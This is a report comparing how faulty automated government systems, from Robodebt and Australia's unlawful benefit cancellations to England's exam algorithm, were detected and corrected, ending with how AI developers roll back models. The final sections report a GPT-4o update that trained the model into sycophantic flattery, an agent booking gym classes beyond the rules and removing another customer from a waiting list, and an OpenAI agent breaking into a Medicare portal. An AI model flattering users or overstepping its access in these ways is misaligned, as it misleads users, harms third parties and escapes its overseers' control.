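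Ofqual could not later lower grades that were too generous, because its rule is that pupils who have not cheated keep any grade they have been awarded.

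## Australia after Robodebt: new safeguards, and automated benefit cancellations that broke the law

England's government dropped its grading algorithm under intense public pressure, and it had replacement grades ready to use. A country can't count on having either such pressure or a ready replacement. After Robodebt, Australia tried to repair its ordinary correction channels, mainly the tribunal and the Ombudsman. Meanwhile, another automated welfare system was unlawfully cancelling people's payments, and neither body noticed.

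### The rebuilt channels

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal whose unpublished rulings had failed to stop Robodebt. Kyrou, later its first president, had described the main changes in his speech that March, while Parliament was still considering them. The tribunal must publish a decision if the president thinks it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. The tribunal can also force a department to attend a hearing, which Carney could not do in 2017. Its leaders must look for systemic problems in its cases, and the president must report these to ministers and agencies.

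The president can also send an important case to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members. Members who are not judges must take the panel's rulings into account in similar cases, though the rulings are not binding as a court's would be. Kyrou expects that in practice a department would have to follow such a ruling or appeal to the Federal Court.

Parliament also revived the defunded Administrative Review Council, which can investigate systemic problems. When the tribunal's president reports a systemic problem, the agency concerned has three months to tell the council what it has done in response. A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman and gives him more access to their records.

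Kyrou argued that under these rules the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt no later than March 2017, the month of Carney's ruling. A senior member would have told the president, who would have sent the next such case to the panel. The department would have had to attend, and the president would have had to publish the result. Kyrou conceded that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the case on terms that suited the applicant. But the president could also have alerted ministers and asked the council to investigate.

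This account of Robodebt is persuasive because tribunal members were already rejecting averaged debts and nobody senior was passing the problem on. Correction would still have been slow, since the scheme had been raising debts for about 20 months by March 2017. The argument also depends on somebody first bringing the error to the tribunal.

Outsiders depend heavily on what the new tribunal's president chooses to publish. According to Carney, the tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Second-tier hearings were public at the old tribunal but are not at the new one.

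### "Must" and "may"

Australians who claim unemployment payments usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Private employment providers under government contract set most of these tasks. Since 2018 a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who don't complete them and have no valid reason.

When someone fails to meet a requirement, their payment is usually suspended until they comply, and they may also get a demerit. People who have five demerits and are assessed as capable of meeting their requirements enter a "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and reapply. At 2025 rates, that wait alone could cost someone already living below the poverty line A$1,673.

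The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia decides the penalties. Until April 2022, if someone in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse for a failure, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel their payment. Parliament then changed the word "must" to "may", so an officer had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate even if the person had no excuse. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

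Parliament had added a question for officers to consider, but nobody changed the software to allow for it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) describes the process. An officer decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The officer never considered the question Parliament had added, and the system gave them no way to do so. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people unlawfully lost their payments.

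The error began with the drafting of the amendment. DEWR's policy staff thought it would bring the law into line with existing practice, so they expected no changes to the system. They assumed that the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to discuss this and its other questions. Four days later, after a meeting, a DEWR email recorded that Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the matter again.

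Routine quality checks were unlikely to find the error, because both agencies took for granted that the automation followed the law.

### Seventeen months to notice, ten to stop

External lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused these cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 964 happened after the lawyers' warning. Another 45 people wrongly lost payments under a separate provision, which DEWR did not pause until 24 September.

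The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the automated cancellations in September 2023, but thought it had no excuse for waiting once it had the draft advice. In his view, the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

The correction lag was about 27 months, slightly longer than for MiDAS, although this error affected far fewer people. DEWR staff did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November 2024, 14 months after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman's new right to agencies' help would have made little difference during those 14 months, because he did not know there was anything to investigate.

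Other faults affected more people. In March 2025 DEWR paused further penalties over legal and operational failures affecting more than 10,000 people, according to a statement by the welfare group ACOSS on Medianet (2025). Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites an estimate that another error put about 310,000 people at risk of having their payments cancelled. They were supposed to have 28 days after receiving notice to contact their provider again, but the system counted from the earlier failure. Most of them presumably kept their payments.

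DEWR also commissioned Deloitte to review the computer system. In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte could not assure the department that any aspect of the system complied with the law. Deloitte later reissued the report to correct faulty citations and its summary of the *Amato* case, and said the changes did not affect its findings.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) found that DEWR oversaw the private providers ineffectively and unfairly treated people who had wrongly lost payments. The providers' decisions do much to determine who moves towards the penalty zone. People often did not know why a provider had made a decision or how to challenge it. According to Shepparton News, many had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

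### Switching the penalties back on

On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two of the paused penalties: cancelling the payments of people who do not reconnect with their provider within four weeks and suspending the payments of people who refuse a job. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027, including the type of cancellation applied to the 964 people. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) attacked the plan when DEWR announced it in August.

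DEWR's secretary, Duggan, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, and that the remaining penalties will stay off until the safeguards are in place. Officers also took part in the 964 unlawful cancellations, so human involvement will be enough only if an officer can now decide not to cancel.

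DEWR planned to start inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, using its own records to identify those most likely to qualify. This should reach more people than a public announcement would, but they still have to apply.

Carney argues that the government can't turn the whole framework off, because it has long-term contracts with large providers and both main parties support making payments conditional on looking for work. He expects repairs to take two years or more. But DEWR has kept the harshest penalties off since 2024 while leaving the rest of the framework in place. The fallback was easy to provide because Services Australia only had to keep paying people.

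### What the tribunal could see

Carney points out that the tribunal neither detected the unlawful cancellations nor referred them to anyone. This criticism applies mostly to the old tribunal, because the new one opened three months after DEWR paused the cancellations that affected the 964. The new tribunal had been open for only about five months when DEWR paused penalties in March 2025.

The new tribunal might not have done any better. Carney's figure for Robodebt was one review per 2,000 debts, and at that rate 964 cancellations would have brought the tribunal about half a case. People who lost a payment could reapply after four weeks, while the target for internal review alone is seven weeks, so reapplying was probably the faster way to get money again.

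Suspensions were far more common. Deloitte found that 194,670 of the 641,135 people with requirements had a payment suspended in a single quarter. According to Carney, the tribunal generally cannot review the providers' decisions behind demerits and suspensions, because they are not final enough. The tribunal was therefore poorly placed to learn about the part of the system that affected the most people.

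### The error that the tribunal did refer

The tribunal's first systemic referral concerned income apportionment, the way Centrelink divided earnings between payment periods. From 2004 to 2020, the law required Centrelink to count wages in the fortnight when a person first earned them. Payslips often covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights without showing which days the person had worked. Centrelink made assumptions about the dates instead of routinely asking employers for them.

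Suppose a woman earns A$600 in one week and nothing in the next. Her payslip covers both weeks, but they fall in different Centrelink fortnights. Under the simplified income test used earlier for Robodebt, her benefit should fall by A$225 in the first fortnight and not at all in the second. If Centrelink assumes she earned A$300 in each week, it cuts her benefit by A$75 in each fortnight, or A$150 in total, and overpays her by A$75. With other work patterns, the same assumption could lead Centrelink to underpay her.

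Each error was small, but Carney puts the number of incorrect payments at 100,000 or more. In August 2024 a panel of the old tribunal, including Kyrou, ruled that the method was unlawful, and officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. In December Kyrou referred the problem to the council as the new tribunal's first systemic issue. The following March the council decided not to hold an inquiry, possibly because the case was already in the courts.

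The Federal Court also found the method unlawful, but for different reasons, and held that a 2020 amendment had made it lawful from then on. In 2026 the High Court dismissed a further appeal. It held that if officials know when someone received income but can't establish when they earned it, they must count it in the fortnight it arrived. The government dealt with the old cases through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme, at a total cost of A$286 million.

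Carney thinks the tribunal handled the referral very well. It did act quickly, but the problem was already known. The Ombudsman had published a report on it in August 2023, 16 months before the referral, and the president had just helped decide the leading case. The episode therefore does not show that the tribunal can find hidden problems.

### Carney's stress test

To test the reforms, Carney imagines a new welfare scheme that works like Robodebt but breaks no law, and another that uses a sophisticated AI model. He finds worrying answers to four questions: whether people would discover how the automation worked, whether they could get a decision reviewed, whether a ruling in one case would help everyone else affected, and whether the government would fix problems once they were exposed.

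The details of such a scheme could easily stay secret, because the government rejected the royal commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Departments are supposed to publish statements about their use of AI, but compliance has been patchy. People could get a fairer hearing than Robodebt's victims did, because departments can no longer hide tribunal rulings so easily. But many automated steps still do not count as decisions people can challenge. One example is the use of a secret algorithm to assign jobseekers to different levels of employment support. The government announced in May 2026 that it would replace this algorithm.

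A ruling against the scheme could now lead to a referral, but nobody can force the agency to make a real correction. Officials responded to the apportionment ruling much faster than to the lawyers' warning about cancellations. Carney blames budget pressure for much of the resistance to correcting errors.

He seems too pessimistic about the tribunal when a scheme is as large as Robodebt. Even one in 2,000 of its debts came to about 400 cases, enough for the tribunal's leaders to see a pattern, and the new panel can correct errors of fact as well as law. But a smaller failure, or one that takes amounts too small for people to dispute, could easily go unnoticed.

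Carney therefore wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The unlawful cancellations support this proposal, because lawyers advising the department found the error and no claimant exposed it through an appeal. He thinks people would probably be adequately protected by independent public hearings before a system starts, like those for planning permission. But he says such hearings have never been a serious option, partly because of cost and delay. Governments also keep large savings measures secret until they announce them, so he suggests starting with a trial that officials can still change.

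### Still waiting for the rules

In July 2023, the royal commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, websites would explain the automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

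The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and took submissions until January 2025. According to Carney, the paper overlooked monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026, three years after the recommendation, ministers assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework but gave little detail. A private member's bill followed in September.

The wait also delayed a safeguard that Parliament had already required. The same 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. DEWR had a draft when the royal commission reported, but held off issuing it to keep it consistent with the government-wide rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that DEWR could have issued it and revised it later. DEWR held a public consultation on a draft in September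 2026 and is still considering the responses.

One general rule does take effect on a set date, 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney thinks this might require a department to reveal that it uses automation, but not how the automation works. A jobseeker could learn that a computer helped cancel her payment without learning that nobody had considered whether to cancel it.

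## What the cases share, where they differ and what caused the delay

With the unlawful cancellations, there are five cases. In the table, "outside ruling" means a ruling against a system's method. In Michigan, this was the US Department of Labor's formal finding, although judges also cleared individual claimants.

| Case | First wrongful outcomes | First internal warning | First adverse outside ruling | Halt | Repayment or other repair, first to latest |
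|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November or December 2014 | March 2017 or earlier | November 2019 | 2020 to at least mid-2028 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | about 2007 | March 2017 | October 2019 | October 2019 | about 2020 to the end of 2027 (target) |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | before launch | November 2015 | August 2015 | 2017 or earlier to 2024 |
| England's exam grades | 13 August 2020 | 16 March 2020 | none | 17 August 2020 | August 2020 |
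| Australian benefit cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023 | none | July 2024 | compensation from October 2026 (planned) |

The correction lag was four days for the English grades, 22 months for MiDAS, 27 months for the cancellations, 52 months for Robodebt and about 12 years for the Dutch case. Slow detection explains little of this. For Robodebt, MiDAS and the English grades, somebody gave a relevant warning before the system affected anyone. The cancellations ran for 17 months before lawyers noticed the error, and for another 10 before the department stopped them.

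Only the Dutch memo came late, and it was probably not the first sign of trouble. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports the parliamentary inquiry's finding that the Council of State, the municipalities' association and the National Ombudsman had all pointed out problems with the legislation.

Stopping a system sooner did not lead to faster repair. The lags before the halt ranged from 22 months to 12 years in Michigan, the Netherlands and Robodebt, but in all three cases the gap between the halt and the last payments is at least eight years. Two of those gaps are based on official schedules, which may slip. In England, repair took days because the replacement grades already existed.

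### Where correction broke down

In the three older welfare cases, the first failure was in the notices. Paul Henman, in *The computer says 'DEBT'*, an early analysis of Robodebt, reports that more than 6,500 of the 217,403 notices sent by March 2017, about 3%, went to out-of-date addresses. Most people probably got their letter, and the larger problem was how they could respond. The public policy scholar Don Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes a web page on which people had to click "Next" to continue. According to text at the bottom, clicking meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it, but many people clicked without reading that far.

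If people didn't respond, the department took this as acceptance of the debt and, Moynihan adds, as confirmation that the algorithm was accurate. Counting silence as agreement makes errors harder to detect, because people are less likely to object to a letter they can't understand. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 letters, of which 800 are wrong. If the letters are clear, perhaps 600 people object and the agency knows it has a problem. If they are baffling, perhaps 50 object and the agency concludes that it was right 95% of the time.

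Michigan and the Netherlands also held it against people when they didn't reply. The burden of proof was especially unreasonable in Australia. According to Henman, Centrelink advised people to keep evidence of their income for six months, then asked for evidence going back as far as six years. It also ignored income records it already had.

Successful appeals did little for people who hadn't appealed, but how often people appealed doesn't explain how long the systems lasted. Claimants appealed about 7% of Michigan's fraud cases. In the Netherlands, about 1.3% of the people who lost childcare benefit after the risk model selected them went to court. For Robodebt, the tribunal ruled on well under 0.1% of debts, yet the Dutch practice lasted more than twice as long as Robodebt. What a ruling obliged the agency to do mattered more. In the Netherlands, one ruling in October 2019 changed the rule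 for everyone, while the Australian department could comply with each of hundreds of rulings by correcting only that person's case.

The agencies also had financial reasons to continue. Robodebt's goal was to save A$4.77 billion, and Moynihan writes that its managers measured success by gross savings, without regard to accuracy. At a Senate hearing in March 2018, a senator told an official named McNamara that the project had been a disaster. McNamara replied, "I'm looking at savings", according to a transcript published by Gizmodo Australia. Michigan's penalty fund and the Dutch fraud-control budget created similar incentives.

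Money can't explain the delay in correcting the cancellations, though. At 2025 rates, making 964 people wait four weeks to reapply saved at most about A$1.6 million, which is trivial for a national welfare system. The department still took ten months to act on its lawyers' warning. Poor internal communication is a likelier cause of the delay. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* quotes the outside review of the system, which found that as late as May 2025, senior officials directly accountable for the system did not know about its deficiencies. Their own secretary had already acknowledged the problems publicly.

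Poor records mainly delayed repair. Australia could not easily identify Robodebt cases in its files, Michigan posted corrections to old addresses, and Dutch officials compensated parents without using records of the letters they had received. England's exam boards, by contrast, had both sets of grades for nearly every pupil. But good records are not enough for quick repair, since Australia knows exactly how many people it unlawfully cut off under the must-or-may error and is still arranging their compensation.

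### Was Robodebt a technological failure?

Henman describes Robodebt as "not a techno-failure" in the title of a 2025 article. Carney summarises this strand of research as blaming an "overly responsive" public service, whose officials were too eager to give ministers what they wanted. Henman had made part of this case in 2017, writing that the scheme was "born as a political actor, but clothed in technical efficiency and objectivity". The scheme began as a savings measure in a government budget, and the minister responsible insisted that it was working even as contrary evidence accumulated.

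Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, said in a statement on Medianet that Robodebt used no AI and was "a human failure at mathematics". Research summarised in ANU's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* traces the scheme to a budget process that made agencies offset new spending. Senior officials had met their targets by extending welfare checks almost every year for three decades, and Robodebt was another extension. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) describes how senior officials avoided recording what they knew about the harm, cast doubt on legal advice and sidelined colleagues who raised concerns.

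*A failure of artificial intelligence* (Graycar and Masters, 2021) goes further and calls the process malign, meant directly or collaterally to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. There is strong evidence that officials concealed the legal problem, but much less that they wanted people to suffer. Pressure to deliver savings is enough to explain what they did.

The best argument for Henman's view is that the central error did not depend on a computer. A clerk with a calculator could have divided annual pay by 26 and raised the same unlawful debt. Dutch caseworkers applied the strict repayment rule themselves, with devastating results. Officials also had legal advice against averaging before they automated it, so they would not have learned anything they needed to know from better software testing.

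The reply is that without automation far fewer people would have been harmed. Van den Hengel accepts this, saying that automation "magnifies" the impact of human decisions. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe write in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* that algorithmic decision-making in welfare has helped both to create harm and to amplify it. On average, Robodebt raised debts at about nine times the rate of the department's earlier manual reviews. The ANU research supports this reply as well as Henman's argument, because if budget pressure had been producing new welfare checks for 30 years, it can't by itself explain why the checks became so much more harmful in 2015.

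Automation also helped make the policy attractive. Checking nine times as many people by hand would have required many more staff, whose wages would have reduced the promised savings. Moynihan notes that the government expected automation and outsourcing to let it pursue overpayments on a scale that individual officials could not manage. Without the software, ministers might not have found the scheme worth running.

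The system also made ordinary technical errors. Henman (2017) describes people whose employer appeared under different names in the tax and welfare records. The system treated these as two employers and doubled the person's income. Henman thought a more sophisticated algorithm could have recognised that they were the same. In *Robodebt*, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) classify the whole scheme as a failed IT project.

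Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the number of people harmed each week from the number of weeks the harm continued. Technology largely explains how many people were harmed each week, but it poorly explains how long the harm lasted. The Dutch strict rule lasted longest even though people applied it, and England abandoned a highly automated system in four days.

The cancellations are a partial exception. Parliament changed "must" to "may", but the software kept applying "must". Officers deciding by hand might also have missed the amendment, but any officer who had read it could have started exercising discretion the next day. Because the software carried out the last step, no officer could do so until somebody changed the system.

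### Law and politics

In the Netherlands, the delay was largely due to how officials and judges chose to read the law, since the Council of State ended the strict practice without any amendment. Legislation still contributed to the harm. The first conclusion of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service is that wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation laid the basis for much of the misery.

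The law in Australia and Michigan favored the people wrongly accused. Both systems operated anyway, but the law gave lawyers grounds to challenge their use.

Moynihan and four co-authors offer a political explanation, "clawback logic", which is an institution's drive to recover money it believes it wrongly paid out. They argue that automation goes badly wrong when this drive becomes its purpose and crowds out other values. The idea fits the three older welfare cases well. Officials who see their job as recovering money will naturally treat a disputed debt as money not yet recovered, and a successful appeal as a loss. The idea fits the cancellations less well and the English grades not at all, although ministers there also stuck to a numerical target, which was to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

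Maarten Bouwmeester's work on checks and balances in the Dutch and other welfare states is more useful for explaining why so many safeguards failed together. In Carney's summary of Bouwmeester's 2025 article, the problems begin during development, with too little attention to legality and proportionality and too little democratic accountability. After launch, secrecy hinders scrutiny, and there is often little interest in examining government algorithms closely. Political pressure to attach conditions to welfare is overwhelming. People who want to challenge a decision face complicated rules and procedures, often without legal aid.

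On this account, adding another watchdog may achieve little if it faces the same secrecy and political pressure. One watchdog's investigation can also keep another from starting its own. In the Robodebt case, according to Henman, Australia's national audit office declined to investigate because the Ombudsman was already doing so. But the Ombudsman had relied on the departments' own account of the law, so neither body independently checked whether the scheme was lawful.

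Political and administrative incentives seem to me the best explanation for most of the delay after a warning, and technology the best explanation for its scale. But the political explanation is easy to construct after the event, because almost any government agency has a budget to protect and officials who want to avoid embarrassment, including agencies that correct their mistakes promptly. To test it, we would need to know whether agencies with less to lose stop faulty systems sooner. The cancellations count somewhat against a purely financial version, since stopping them would have cost the department almost nothing.

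A scandal can also change officials' incentives. In 2024, after Robodebt, Australian officials suspended recovery of the income-apportionment debts fairly quickly once a tribunal panel ruled against the method. Moynihan argues that politicians underestimate the political risks of failed automation. If so, a scandal may do as much as a new law to speed up the next correction, at least while people remember it.

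### Is a human in the loop enough?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 such policies, found two problems with the obvious remedy of requiring a person to approve each decision. People are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could examine this justification before the agency goes ahead.

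The five cases provide some evidence on the first problem. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved an investigator, about half the rate for those made by computer. Even if the investigators' involvement explains the whole difference, having them handle all 62,784 cases the agency reviewed would still have produced about 27,600 false findings. The investigators often had only the same averaged wages to go on as the computer.

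Robodebt staff sometimes had the information to question a debt but lacked the authority to stop it. According to Henman, Centrelink directed its officers not to halt the process even when they suspected that a debt was wrong. It also told officers not to help people who wanted to contest a debt in person or by phone, but to send them to the online system, even when it wasn't working for them. An officer took part in each of the 964 unlawful cancellations, so those would also have satisfied a rule requiring human involvement.

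Dutch caseworkers came closest to real human review. They left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 37% of the childcare cases that the risk model selected, which is some evidence that people don't simply defer to a computer's score. They still ruined families because the rule they applied was wrong.

Human reviewers can catch decisions that depart from a rule, but they are much less likely to correct the rule itself, because a caseworker who carefully follows an unjust rule will consistently make unjust decisions. Correcting the rule takes someone who sees the pattern across many cases and can change the policy.

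Moynihan also favours keeping humans in the loop, partly so that employees can warn of failures, and he thinks that removing them makes gradual correction less likely. Robodebt's compliance officers raised problems in early 2016, in person and in writing, but the agency's leaders dismissed their concerns. A warning system therefore needs someone who is required to respond to warnings, preferably someone whose performance is not judged by the savings.

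Human review is also expensive, which gives agencies a reason to make it superficial. Robodebt raised an average of about 3,500 debts a week. Spending an hour on each would require 100 officers working 35 hours a week, while spending three minutes on each would require only five. Both arrangements include human review, but an officer cannot phone an employer and reconstruct a year's earnings in three minutes. If a policy requires human review without specifying the time, information and authority that reviewers get, agencies will tend to adopt the cheaper arrangement.

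Some protections need less staff time. Moynihan recommends piloting a system first and making its default non-punitive. If someone fails to reply to a letter, for example, the agency could leave their benefit unchanged until it has reached them or found independent evidence. This would let some overpayments continue, and a few people would exploit it. But an overpayment is usually easier to recover than a home lost because of a false debt.

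### The Post Office prosecutions

A British case shows that these problems also occur outside welfare. According to *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025), 736 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting between 2000 and 2014. Bugs and other defects in Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu built for the Post Office, had caused it to show shortfalls in their accounts. Horizon was therefore a technical failure in a way that Robodebt's averaging was not, though Ng stresses that officials made deliberate choices in both cases.

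Criminal courts should have been a much stronger safeguard than a benefits tribunal, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so defendants had to cast doubt on software that the Post Office controlled. Robodebt recipients similarly had to disprove a calculation that nobody had explained. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions in bulk, so people no longer had to appeal one at a time. The law cleared people who had given up on the courts, but it risked also clearing some who had stolen money. The Dutch government accepted a similar risk when it decided to believe parents without checking for missing letters.

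### What a few notorious cases can't tell us

All five cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Governments also run automated systems that work well, or that fail briefly and get fixed before the press reports on them. Moynihan gives the example of automatic renewals for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, which can spare people paperwork and help them keep their cover. Since we don't know how many such systems exist, we can't use these cases to estimate how often automation fails or how long a typical correction takes.

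The warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Inquiries search the files of failed projects for memos that predicted the failure, but nobody does the same for projects that succeeded. Large projects probably attract internal objections even when the projects are sound. An agency that halted a system after every objection would stop many useful systems, though we can't work out how many from these cases. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt deserved more weight than most objections because it concerned a specific statutory requirement that officials could have checked.

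Five cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. England differed from the others in having a shared results day, a university deadline, sympathetic victims and a ready fallback all at once. Two of the cases come from the same Australian welfare system, and the second happened while the country was still dealing with the first.

The cases can disprove general claims more easily than they can establish them. Robodebt shows that a right of appeal does not always stop an unlawful system, and the 964 cancellations show that involving an officer does not always make a decision lawful. To estimate how much any safeguard helps, researchers would need to choose a set of automated systems before knowing which would fail, then record their errors, the warnings about them and the time each correction took.

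## How frontier AI systems are corrected or withdrawn after release

Australia and Michigan could have switched off their welfare software on any day. The developer of a frontier model often has the same power. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can replace the model for every user within a day or so. This makes some faulty AI models much easier to correct than Robodebt was, but only for some kinds of harm.

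### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts its own model can usually correct it fastest by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer can also turn off a feature such as web browsing, revoke an agent's access to other software, or go back to an earlier version of the model. Going back doesn't require new training, because a version is essentially a stored file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

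Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If a fault turns up later, they can release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch to it, but they can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Roetzer told Marketing AI Institute that nobody could have rolled back a faulty update to OpenAI's GPT-4o if the model had been open. Many users of an open model would probably switch to the corrected version, but someone who likes the faulty one, or has found a harmful use for it, has no reason to.

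The developer of an agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, can cut off its access in seconds, but this does not undo what the agent has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes a small example reported by ABC News. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The customer who lost the place had no dealings with the agent or its developer, and presumably had to rely on the gym to notice and correct the problem.

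Disclosed data is harder still to recover. If an agent copies confidential files, the developer can delete its own copy, but it can't be sure that no other copies exist or make people forget what they have read.

Even where a rollback is possible, it can break products that businesses have built around the new version's behavior. The damage tends to grow the longer the new version has been in use, because more customers come to rely on it and fewer still have systems that work with the old one.

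Rolling back an update can bring back faults that the update fixed. Suppose an update cuts the share of medical questions that a model gets wrong from 2% to 1%, but makes it encourage reckless decisions in 0.5% of conversations about personal problems. A rollback would remove the reckless advice but double the rate of medical errors. Which version is safer depends on how many people ask each kind of question and how badly a wrong answer hurts them, and the developer may have to decide before it has good figures on either.

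### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

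Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins:

candid: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

If user ratings make up half the score, the flattering answer scores 0.70 and the alternative 0.60. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total, so a modest change in the weighting can change which answer the model learns to give.

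OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

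Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured users' approval, which training had just rewarded the model for winning. A flattering model ought to do well on it. Robodebt's managers had a similar problem when they took silence as agreement, because their measure of success also improved when the system was wrong. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of what training had rewarded. The testers were right this time, though OpenAI gives no figures on how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

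OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a 29 April post in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that all free users had the old version back and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

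People used OpenAI's faulty version for about five days, roughly as long as English pupils had the algorithm's grades. In both cases a replacement was ready, and the change reached everyone at nearly the same time, so people could compare their experiences. Reverting was easier for OpenAI than for the English government, because OpenAI needed nobody else's agreement and lost little by going back.

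The rollback did not help people who had already acted on the model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led even one in 10,000 of them into a harmful decision, that would be 50,000 people. Nobody knows the real number. The changes OpenAI announced concern future launches and include no attempt to find or help these users. Finding them would have been difficult and might have meant searching people's private conversations.

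OpenAI had also considered the update too subtle to announce. Its release notes contained little about what had changed, so users had to discover the new behavior themselves. The company promised to announce even small updates in future and to describe their known limitations. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

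### The Medicare portal breach

Millions of users saw the GPT-4o fault. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during internal work at the company, where the public could not see what it was doing.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, where it read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

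The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted data or kept its access to the server. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but also reports that the agent did not access anyone's medical records.

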